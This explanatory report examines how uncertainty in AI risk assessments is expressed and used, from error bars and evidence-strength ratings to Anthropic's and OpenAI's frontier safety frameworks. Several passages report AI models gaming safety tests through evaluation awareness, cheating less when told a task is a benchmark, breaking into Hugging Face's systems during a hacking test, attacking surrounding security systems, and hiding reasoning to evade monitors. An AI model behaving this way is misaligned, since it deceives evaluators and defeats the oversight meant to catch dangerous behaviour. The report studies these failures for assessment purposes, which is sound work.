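By convention, researchers call an effect of about 0.2 small and one of about 0.5 medium. The range therefore made people see more uncertainty but only slightly reduced their trust in the figure, and it had no detectable effect on their trust in the source. Some loss of trust in the figure is reasonable, since readers have learned that it is less exact than it looked.

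The researchers repeated the test with 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article about unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (0.19 standard deviations) and had no detectable effect on trust. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty or trust.

Less encouragingly, readers noticed that a figure was uncertain but not how uncertain it was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, or changed the caveat to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower, neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was. If the same is true of risk ratings, someone who sees only B's range of 0.02% to 0.99% may react much as they would to C's range of 0.28% to 0.39%. But each participant saw only one version, and a reader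 who saw B and C side by side would probably notice the difference.

The findings on trust have held up in a much larger sample. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Adding a vague caveat instead lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study of 2,309 people in Britain, the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the source, and the caveat lowered trust only in the figure.

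### When a weak-evidence label changes the estimate

Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty about a figure, which a range expresses, from indirect uncertainty about the evidence behind it, which a confidence grade expresses. The experiments on ranges therefore don't show how people respond to a label such as "weak evidence".

*The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 2,140 Americans in total, that tested a label stating the quality of the evidence. Participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of Covid-19. Those who read that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information less than those who saw no label (by 0.25 standard deviations) and thought eye protection was less effective (by 0.19 standard deviations).

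These readers partly combined the estimate with the quality of the evidence, which a two-part report is meant to keep apart. A low evidence grade made eye protection seem less beneficial to them. If people react to risk ratings in the same way, "0.33%, weak evidence" could make B seem less dangerous than "0.33%" alone, whereas a combined score would raise B's rating. An assessor can reduce the chance of this misreading by stating what the weak evidence implies, for example that B's true failure rate could be three times the estimate.

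### An ignored caveat or a misleading score

The case for a combined score is strongest where decision-makers ignore a separate confidence statement, as risk managers generally have with the EPA's toxicity values. If a company's software automatically approves every system that scores below 0.5%, a note about weak evidence won't stop B's release, but using the upper bound of 0.99% as B's score will.

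The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment did use confidence statements, which suggests that people ignore them partly because of where and how assessors present them. Assessors can put the statement beside the estimate, give a numerical range, and say whether more study could change the decision. These changes would not help the reader of a combined score of 0.99%, who still could not tell whether to order repairs or more tests.

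The officials' response to disagreement suggests that a separate statement can prolong a delay that produces no new information. A combined score can do the same, because a system that fails on its upper bound may stay on hold with no plan for testing it. Under either practice, a company could require anyone who proposes waiting to name the test, the result that would change the decision, and what would be lost by waiting. For B, they could propose running 300 more trials and releasing it if no more than one fails. For C, no feasible test is likely to change the decision, so the company should not wait.

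Both practices also depend on assessors recognising how little they know. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), about 2,000 national security officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), they were consistently overconfident about both current facts and future events, as the general public is. An assessor with the same bias would write "high confidence" too often in a two-part report and add too small a margin to a combined score. But the two-part report records the assessor's stated confidence, so someone can later count how often the high-confidence judgements were wrong.

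## Which kinds of ignorance about an AI system can be put into a number?

More trials would narrow the range for System B's failure rate, but much of assessors' ignorance about AI systems has little to do with the number of trials. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute most uncertainty about advanced AI to ignorance. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often have no access to a model's weights. Developers also create a model's internal workings by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, rather than designing each part as aeroplane engineers do, so nobody has a blueprint from which to predict its behaviour.

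An error bar is a range calculated from test results, such as B's 0.02% to 0.99%. It covers only one of these five sources of ignorance:

| What the assessor doesn't know | Does more of the same testing help? | Does the error bar cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate, because there were too few trials | Yes | Yes |
| The system's full ability, because the tests didn't draw it out | No | No, but the result is a minimum |
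| How the system behaves when it doesn't recognise a test | Only if it fails to recognise some tests | No |
| How it behaves in conditions the tests left out | No | No, unless the assessor adds a range for them |
| Harms nobody has thought of | Rarely | No |

Tests of dangerous abilities show what testers got a system to do, which may be less than it can do. In an invented example, a model solves 2 of 40 hacking tasks. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 15%. Testers then give it better tools and more time, and it solves 10 of the 40, or 25%. The bound was correct for the original set-up, but testing more tasks the same way would only have narrowed the uncertainty around a figure that was too low. Because the error is known to be an underestimate, an assessor can raise the estimate by a margin based on how much similar improvements raised earlier models'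 scores. This doesn't work once a model passes nearly every task, a problem Anthropic faced in its 2026 risk ratings.

Assessors can put a number on unfamiliar conditions of use only if they know what those conditions are, as in the earlier example of testing B on children's cases. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model in a laboratory can show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere or interact with users and other models.

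Test results reveal little about a harm that nobody thought to look for, but an assessor could still roughly estimate the chance of having missed one from past assessments. If one in 20 assessments of similar systems had missed a serious harm, the estimate for the current one would be about 5%. That figure would not show how severe the missed harm was, so the assessor would also have to guess its severity to calculate the expected harm.

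### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make a clean test record almost worthless, because the 0.99% upper bound on B's failure rate assumes that B fails as often in tests as in use.

Suppose B recognises a share r of its trials as tests and never fails in those. In the other trials, and in real use, it fails at a rate p. The chance of 300 clean trials is then (1 − (1 − r) × p)^300, instead of (1 − p)^300. With a uniform prior, the upper bound on p changes as follows:

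| Share of trials that B recognises | 95% upper bound on failures in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 78% |
| All | 95% |

The 95% in the last row is the bound that the uniform prior gives before any testing. If B recognises every test, the assessor learns nothing about its failure rate in use, even from a million clean trials. If B fails to recognise 1% of the tests, 30,000 clean trials would bring the bound down to about 1%. But the assessor needs to know r to choose the right row, and can't work it out from a clean record, which looks the same in every row.

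A measurement of evaluation awareness can also go out of date quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months.

Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a system look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an AI agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six had lower success rates in the tests than in real use.

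The models' beliefs about a test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they recognised it as a test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

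An informal experiment on another model found a change in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the task was artificial, so these figures are not rates of cheating in real use. The line also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about purpose.

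These results are evidence against a fixed penalty for evaluation awareness. If an assessor had raised the risk scores of the six models in the OpenAI study because the models might recognise tests, the scores would have moved further from the models' behaviour in use. Measuring the gap between behaviour in tests and in use is better, and OpenAI has begun to track it. But this requires a record of real use, which a new model doesn't have, and the most serious failures may be too rare to compare.

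### Watching systems in use

Monitoring a system in real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it helps only if the monitors notice the system's failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

The calculation for evaluation awareness applies here too. If monitors catch every failure, 300 uses without a detected failure give an upper bound of 0.99% on the failure rate. If they catch half, the bound is 2.0%, and if they catch one in ten, it is 9.9%.

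*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that it could weaken. The institute has since tested frontier models for the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers anticipated. The monitor is typically another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

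Researchers also rely on reasoning text to measure evaluation awareness, often by checking whether a model writes that it seems to be in a test. If a newer model writes this less often, it may be recognising fewer tests or writing down less of its reasoning. Similarly, if monitors start to miss more failures and nobody notices, the recorded failure rate falls and the system looks safer.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

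When the danger is that people will misuse a system, an assessor has to estimate how much harm they could do with it, as well as what it can do. The most developed attempt to do this with numbers is from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four factors:

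Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, cause $50 million of damage a year. An AI system that raised every factor by 20% would roughly double that. (The figures are invented.)

The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using historical data and expert review. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could complete particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

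For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five imaginary experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each repetition, a computer picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The spread of the results therefore includes each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

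In almost every scenario, the spread grew as AI became more capable. Some of this growth is only a matter of scale, because tripling every estimate also triples the spread. But the human experts' distributions had fatter tails at higher capability even after rescaling. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and their ranges were narrowest for the best AI of October 2025. In eight of the nine scenarios, the spread comes from simulated experts, whose estimates may not reflect growing ignorance as people's do.

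Ranges that are too narrow can also lower the estimate itself. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the values are 1, 2 and 30, the mean is 6.5. Lowering only the highest value to 6 reduces the mean to 2.5. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of October 2025 reduced the expected damage in the models. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrower and more symmetrical ranges. The simulated experts also thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers.

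The human experts' ranges also had problems. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range to allow for being wrong, but some experts did this much more consistently than others. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. These correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could have been far from the truth.

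### What the distributions leave out

A distribution from these models describes how unsure the estimators are about one kind of attack if the model's assumptions hold. Murray and colleagues discuss many omissions, which would change the estimates in different directions:

| Left out | Probable effect on the estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks | Too high |
| Safeguards that keep attackers from using the AI's dangerous abilities | Too high |
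| Entirely new kinds of attack | Too low |
| Harm that isn't economic, such as loss of life | Too low |
| A separate estimate of rare, extremely costly attacks | Probably too low |

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. For example, the researchers could multiply the damage by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. They assumed unrestricted access because determined attackers could get past the safeguards on leading models. Entirely new attacks are much harder to include. The researchers say these would need a different kind of model because there are no past cases to start from.

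Some omissions make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so extending only the top of the range can't correct for them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the models can help people prioritize risks. In a forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, they add that an explicit model makes disagreements clear. If experts gave only a total, nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the number of attackers or the damage from each attack.

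### What 22 experts could not agree on

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risks. (Malcolm Murray, the lead researcher on the cyberattack models, co-wrote the paper.) The discussion suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards, but it is less suitable for showing that a system is below a risk limit, which requires an upper bound.

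The experts disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can represent more of the steps between an AI's ability and the harm, but each step needs an estimate, and good data are scarce. Several participants thought extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy. Extra detail also adds relationships between the estimates, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

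This assumption can change the result a lot. In the earlier example of three independent inputs, the 95th percentile of their product was about 16 times its median. If all three rise and fall together, it is 125 times the median, the same figure an assessor gets by multiplying the three cautious values. So the objection that cautious inputs multiply into an exaggerated score is weaker for AI abilities that tend to improve together.

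*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman, Newman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of model, which estimates the chance that a cyber threat crosses a chosen risk limit. The model includes defences and explicitly represents the links between factors, but the number of estimates it needs can grow exponentially. A yes-or-no factor that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

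Workshop participants also disagreed about simulated experts. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and their time is expensive, so some participants asked whether language models could replace them. Others objected that nobody had shown the models' estimates to be accurate. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the estimates would come from the same kind of system the assessor is judging. More capable models might bias the estimates.

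The experts also did not settle how to validate a risk model. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Researchers can test parts of a risk model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the result changes much. If it doesn't, an error in that input matters little, but the model could still be wrong.

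There was more agreement about using several models instead of one. If models built on different assumptions give similar results, an assessor can be more confident in those results. If the results differ, the assessor can see which assumptions matter. Two models might also give different damage estimates but rank the same safeguard first, and that ranking may be all a company needs to know.

### Rating the strength of knowledge

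For ignorance that no range covers, risk scientists have proposed a rating in words. Wilson and colleagues recommend that AI assessors accompany each statement of uncertainty with a rating of the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They point to criteria that Roger Flage and Terje Aven, risk researchers at the University of Stavanger in Norway, published in 2009:

| | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge | System B |
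|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications | Nobody has checked that the trials resemble use |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable | Only 300 trials |
| Experts | Broad agreement | No agreement | Nobody has asked them |
| Understanding | Good, with accurate models | Poor, or with inaccurate models | Nobody can predict B's behaviour from its design |

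Knowledge is strong only if it meets all four conditions in the "strong" column, weak if it meets even one in the "weak" column, and moderate otherwise. Nearly every assessment of an advanced AI system would count as weak, because nobody understands these systems well. System A, with its 30,000 trials, would get the same overall rating as B. The four judgements are more useful when an assessor reports them separately, since A would then rate higher than B on data.

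The rating describes the available knowledge, not the quality of the assessor's work. As Wilson and colleagues note, a careful assessment with little data can be better than one that has more data but is less open about its assumptions. This gives assessors a reason not to mention doubtful assumptions, because admitting to one may worsen the rating.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest expressing ignorance as a range of probabilities. In their résumé-screening case, the two thresholds for discrimination give a range from about 20% to 57%. But the range reflects only the thresholds they tried. With a threshold of 90%, even more screenings would have counted as discriminatory, so the range depends on which alternatives the assessor thinks of.

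Strength-of-knowledge ratings are subjective too. One assessor may find it very reasonable to assume that B's trials resemble real use, while another calls it a strong simplification. Wilson and colleagues accept that any measurement of risk is "inter-subjective at best", meaning that people can agree on it but it is never independent of their judgement. B's upper bound also depends on judgement, through the choice of prior and an assumption about the trials. A rating without reasons only adds another opinion, but if assessors explain their rating, others can at least see the assumption and challenge it.

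### Publishing the evidence itself

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, would go further and publish the evidence as well as the judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to ask an outside evaluator to approve a company's safety claims. She thinks evaluators should investigate the risk as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

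She expects three benefits. Companies could learn which safety methods work for their competitors, details they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could take part. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. This last benefit partly answers the objection that ratings are subjective, because someone who doubts a rating of "weak" or "strong" could examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion.

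A company that has to accept or reject B still needs a rating, because few managers have the time or expertise to interpret raw test results. Some evidence also has to stay private, and for that evidence readers still depend on the evaluator's judgement. In a recent investigation, METR published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code. Participants in the workshop wanted general findings to be public but detailed attack scenarios to go only to trusted organisations, since the details could help attackers. Publishing the tests could also make them easier for later models to recognise.

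## How do AI developers and regulators treat a danger that tests cannot rule out?

Companies have to choose a model's safeguards before releasing it, even if the tests give no clear answer. Several have published a policy for making this choice, called a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

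### From test results to safeguards

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 matched each capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard. All of Anthropic's models had to meet at least ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers.

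To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to do four things:

- Identify the most likely and most serious ways people could cause harm with the model.
- Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- Show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out.
- Forecast informally whether further training would change the results before the next round of tests.

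If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that it could be doing this for a long time with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold. The company therefore has the burden of proof, as in the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle.

In the earlier examples, such a rule might require stronger safeguards for any system whose 95% upper bound is above 0.5%. System C, with a bound of 0.39%, would stay in the lower class. System B would move up because its bound is 0.99%, although it has never failed, and so would the system with 268 failures in 30,000 trials. The rule is a combined score with only two values, so a bound of 0.51% has the same effect as one of 50%.

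### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic published its evidence in the model's system card, which reports safety tests. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4.

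These are some of the results, with the limits Anthropic had set:

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial, score relative to the internet-only group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
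| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger. A rough calculation supports that judgement. Anthropic reports the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. Suppose that each group had nine people and that the 13 points are the standard deviation of individual scores. The standard error of each average is then 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points, which is 17% of the first average and 7% of the second. Together they give the ratio an error of about 18.6%:

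95% upper bound = 2.53 × e^(1.645 × 0.186) = about 3.4

The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 2.3. The trial therefore rules out an increase above 2.8 times for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, which matches Anthropic's decisions. If the 13 points are already the standard error, the trial does not rule out such an increase for either model.

The trial could hardly have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, short of the fivefold limit. (Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too.)

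The virology results required more judgement. Opus 4 scored above the "ruled in" limit on one task, yet Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored between the limits on both tasks and stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation in that range. Anthropic had other evidence for treating the models differently. Deloitte's experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 performed much like an earlier model. Both models still made critical errors. An outsider could not have determined from the published limits alone which model needed ASL-3.

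Anthropic called the decision precautionary and wrote that it could not "conclusively rule out" the need for ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes substantial safeguards. Separate AI models called classifiers check requests and answers as they happen and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It protects the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so stealing a file as large as a model would take long enough for somebody to notice.

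Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) reported in February that biological risk was still in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

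### ChatGPT agent and a missing proof

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer, and classified it as High in biology, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition but had chosen a "precautionary approach".

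OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Automated systems also flagged potentially unsafe requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who believed releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure the danger was real.

The test results may not explain why OpenAI classed this model as High. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that the model performed similarly on OpenAI's tests to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. OpenAI may have treated them differently because an agent that can use a computer may be more helpful to a novice than a chatbot with the same knowledge, or because it had come to trust its tests less. The statement that evidence is not definitive doesn't distinguish between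 these reasons.

It also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A month later OpenAI placed the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same class, using almost identical wording about definitive evidence. A reader comparing the two announcements cannot tell whether OpenAI had learned anything about the danger in between.

### Astra and critical cyber capability

OpenAI's third case began on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

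After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical capability in its Astra model and immediately tightened its controls. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model whenever it was used internally with tools, and planned further tests with government agencies and outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

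Doubt about Astra was only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the preliminary evidence about Astra and an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident, and required monitoring of all of Astra's work with tools after the finding of 7 August.

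This doubt was soon resolved, unlike the one about Opus 4. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical definition. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

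The difference from biology is partly due to what testers can observe. A working attack on a computer in a laboratory directly demonstrates the ability. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so assessors have to infer the danger from written plans, questions and harmless laboratory work. "Cannot rule out" may therefore describe the evidence for a few weeks in some fields and for years in others.

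OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, but some of the evidence for that was uncertain too. One test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". System B's clean record has the same limitation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes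 evade monitors when testers told it to.

### Warning levels and safety margins

Under other frameworks, developers respond to doubt in smaller steps. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before it reaches the critical capability level. An alert means the model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company then examines the model more closely and prepares a response. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it was still below the critical level.

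Having both an alert level and a critical level gives readers more information than a single boundary would, because reaching each one is a separate finding. The alert also demands less of the company, since it leads to more investigation and planning without automatically requiring the full safeguards. If the investigation is as inconclusive as Anthropic's was, the company still has to decide which safeguards to use in the meantime.

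The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI designed a framework with three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and for those in the red zone, developers must suspend deployment, development or both. When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, it was "unable to rule out" that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A middle zone makes such doubt less disruptive without removing it, because developers must strengthen the safeguards on a model that might be yellow but do not have to suspend work on it.

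The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, builds uncertainty into the limit on acceptable risk. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define what level of risk they will accept and must include a "safety margin" when they compare a model's risk with that level. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that the safeguards fail.

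Suppose a company considers a model unacceptable without further safeguards if it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Better tools have typically raised earlier models' scores by 10 percentage points after testing, and the company allows another 5 for updates to the model. It therefore sets the limit at 35%. A model that scores 20% is acceptable, while one that scores 40% is not, even though it is below 50%. (The figures are invented.)

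The outcome is still either acceptable or unacceptable, but the company has to work out how large a margin to add for its doubts. If it publishes the figures, readers can see that the second model failed because of the margin. European banks likewise add a visible margin to their estimates. If the company later runs the tests with better tools, it can reduce the 10-point margin. If the testers have already raised the score to allow for better tools, the company should leave the margin out to avoid counting the same ignorance twice.

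The code doesn't set the size of the margin. One company could choose 2 points and another 15, and for a danger like biological weapons there may be no record to calculate either figure from.

### When a whole class is worth the cost

Moving a model up a class is much simpler than calculating a margin because it requires no probability. It also lets a company act before it has proof. In Astra's case, OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed the danger, and during that time the model could already break into well-protected systems. One case doesn't show how often such doubts will prove justified, but waiting for confirmation here would have meant weeks of work with weaker controls.

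Expected harm can justify the same policy if the safeguards cost little relative to the harm they might prevent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 and stronger safeguards would prevent all of it. If the safeguards cost 2, they are worth adding when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. If they cost 20, the chance has to be above 20%. It is therefore reasonable to add inexpensive safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out danger, but that threshold may be too low for expensive ones unless the possible loss is also larger.

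The cost of safeguards varies widely. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it reported great expense and delay from securing its research systems. Safeguards can also burden legitimate users by wrongly blocking or slowing their work.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 after concluding that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to keeping ASL-3 protections or better against biological and chemical weapons. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. This keeps the burden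 of proof on developers, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet the most demanding recommendations unilaterally.

GovAI's analysis concludes that, on balance, being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. The change still shows a weakness in rules triggered by doubt. These rules are most useful for dangers that are hard to test, but a company is most likely to abandon them when they would require safeguards it can't provide.

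### When every model ends up in the top class

A class also becomes less informative as more models enter it, and this can happen simply because the tests can no longer rule out danger. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 asked virology questions that included images. Human experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which stayed at ASL-2, had already scored higher, so the test could no longer clear any newer model. When a company runs out of tests that could clear a capable but harmless model, it puts every new model in a higher class because it is uncertain.

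Requiring a pass on every test has a similar effect. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing to clear a safe model. The chance that a safe model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the company responds to weak evidence by adding tests, that chance rises.

Some of these models may be dangerous, and strong safeguards on all of them may be the right policy. But a regulator can then no longer use the class to decide which model to examine first. A separate statement of the evidence could help with that decision, for example by showing that one model had broken into a browser while another had only exhausted the available tests.

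### One label for two findings

The companies did explain their doubts in the original announcements, and OpenAI changed its wording for Astra from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September. But people who repeat the classification can easily lose this distinction. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presents the danger from ChatGPT agent as established, although the article says only that the model "might" raise the risk.

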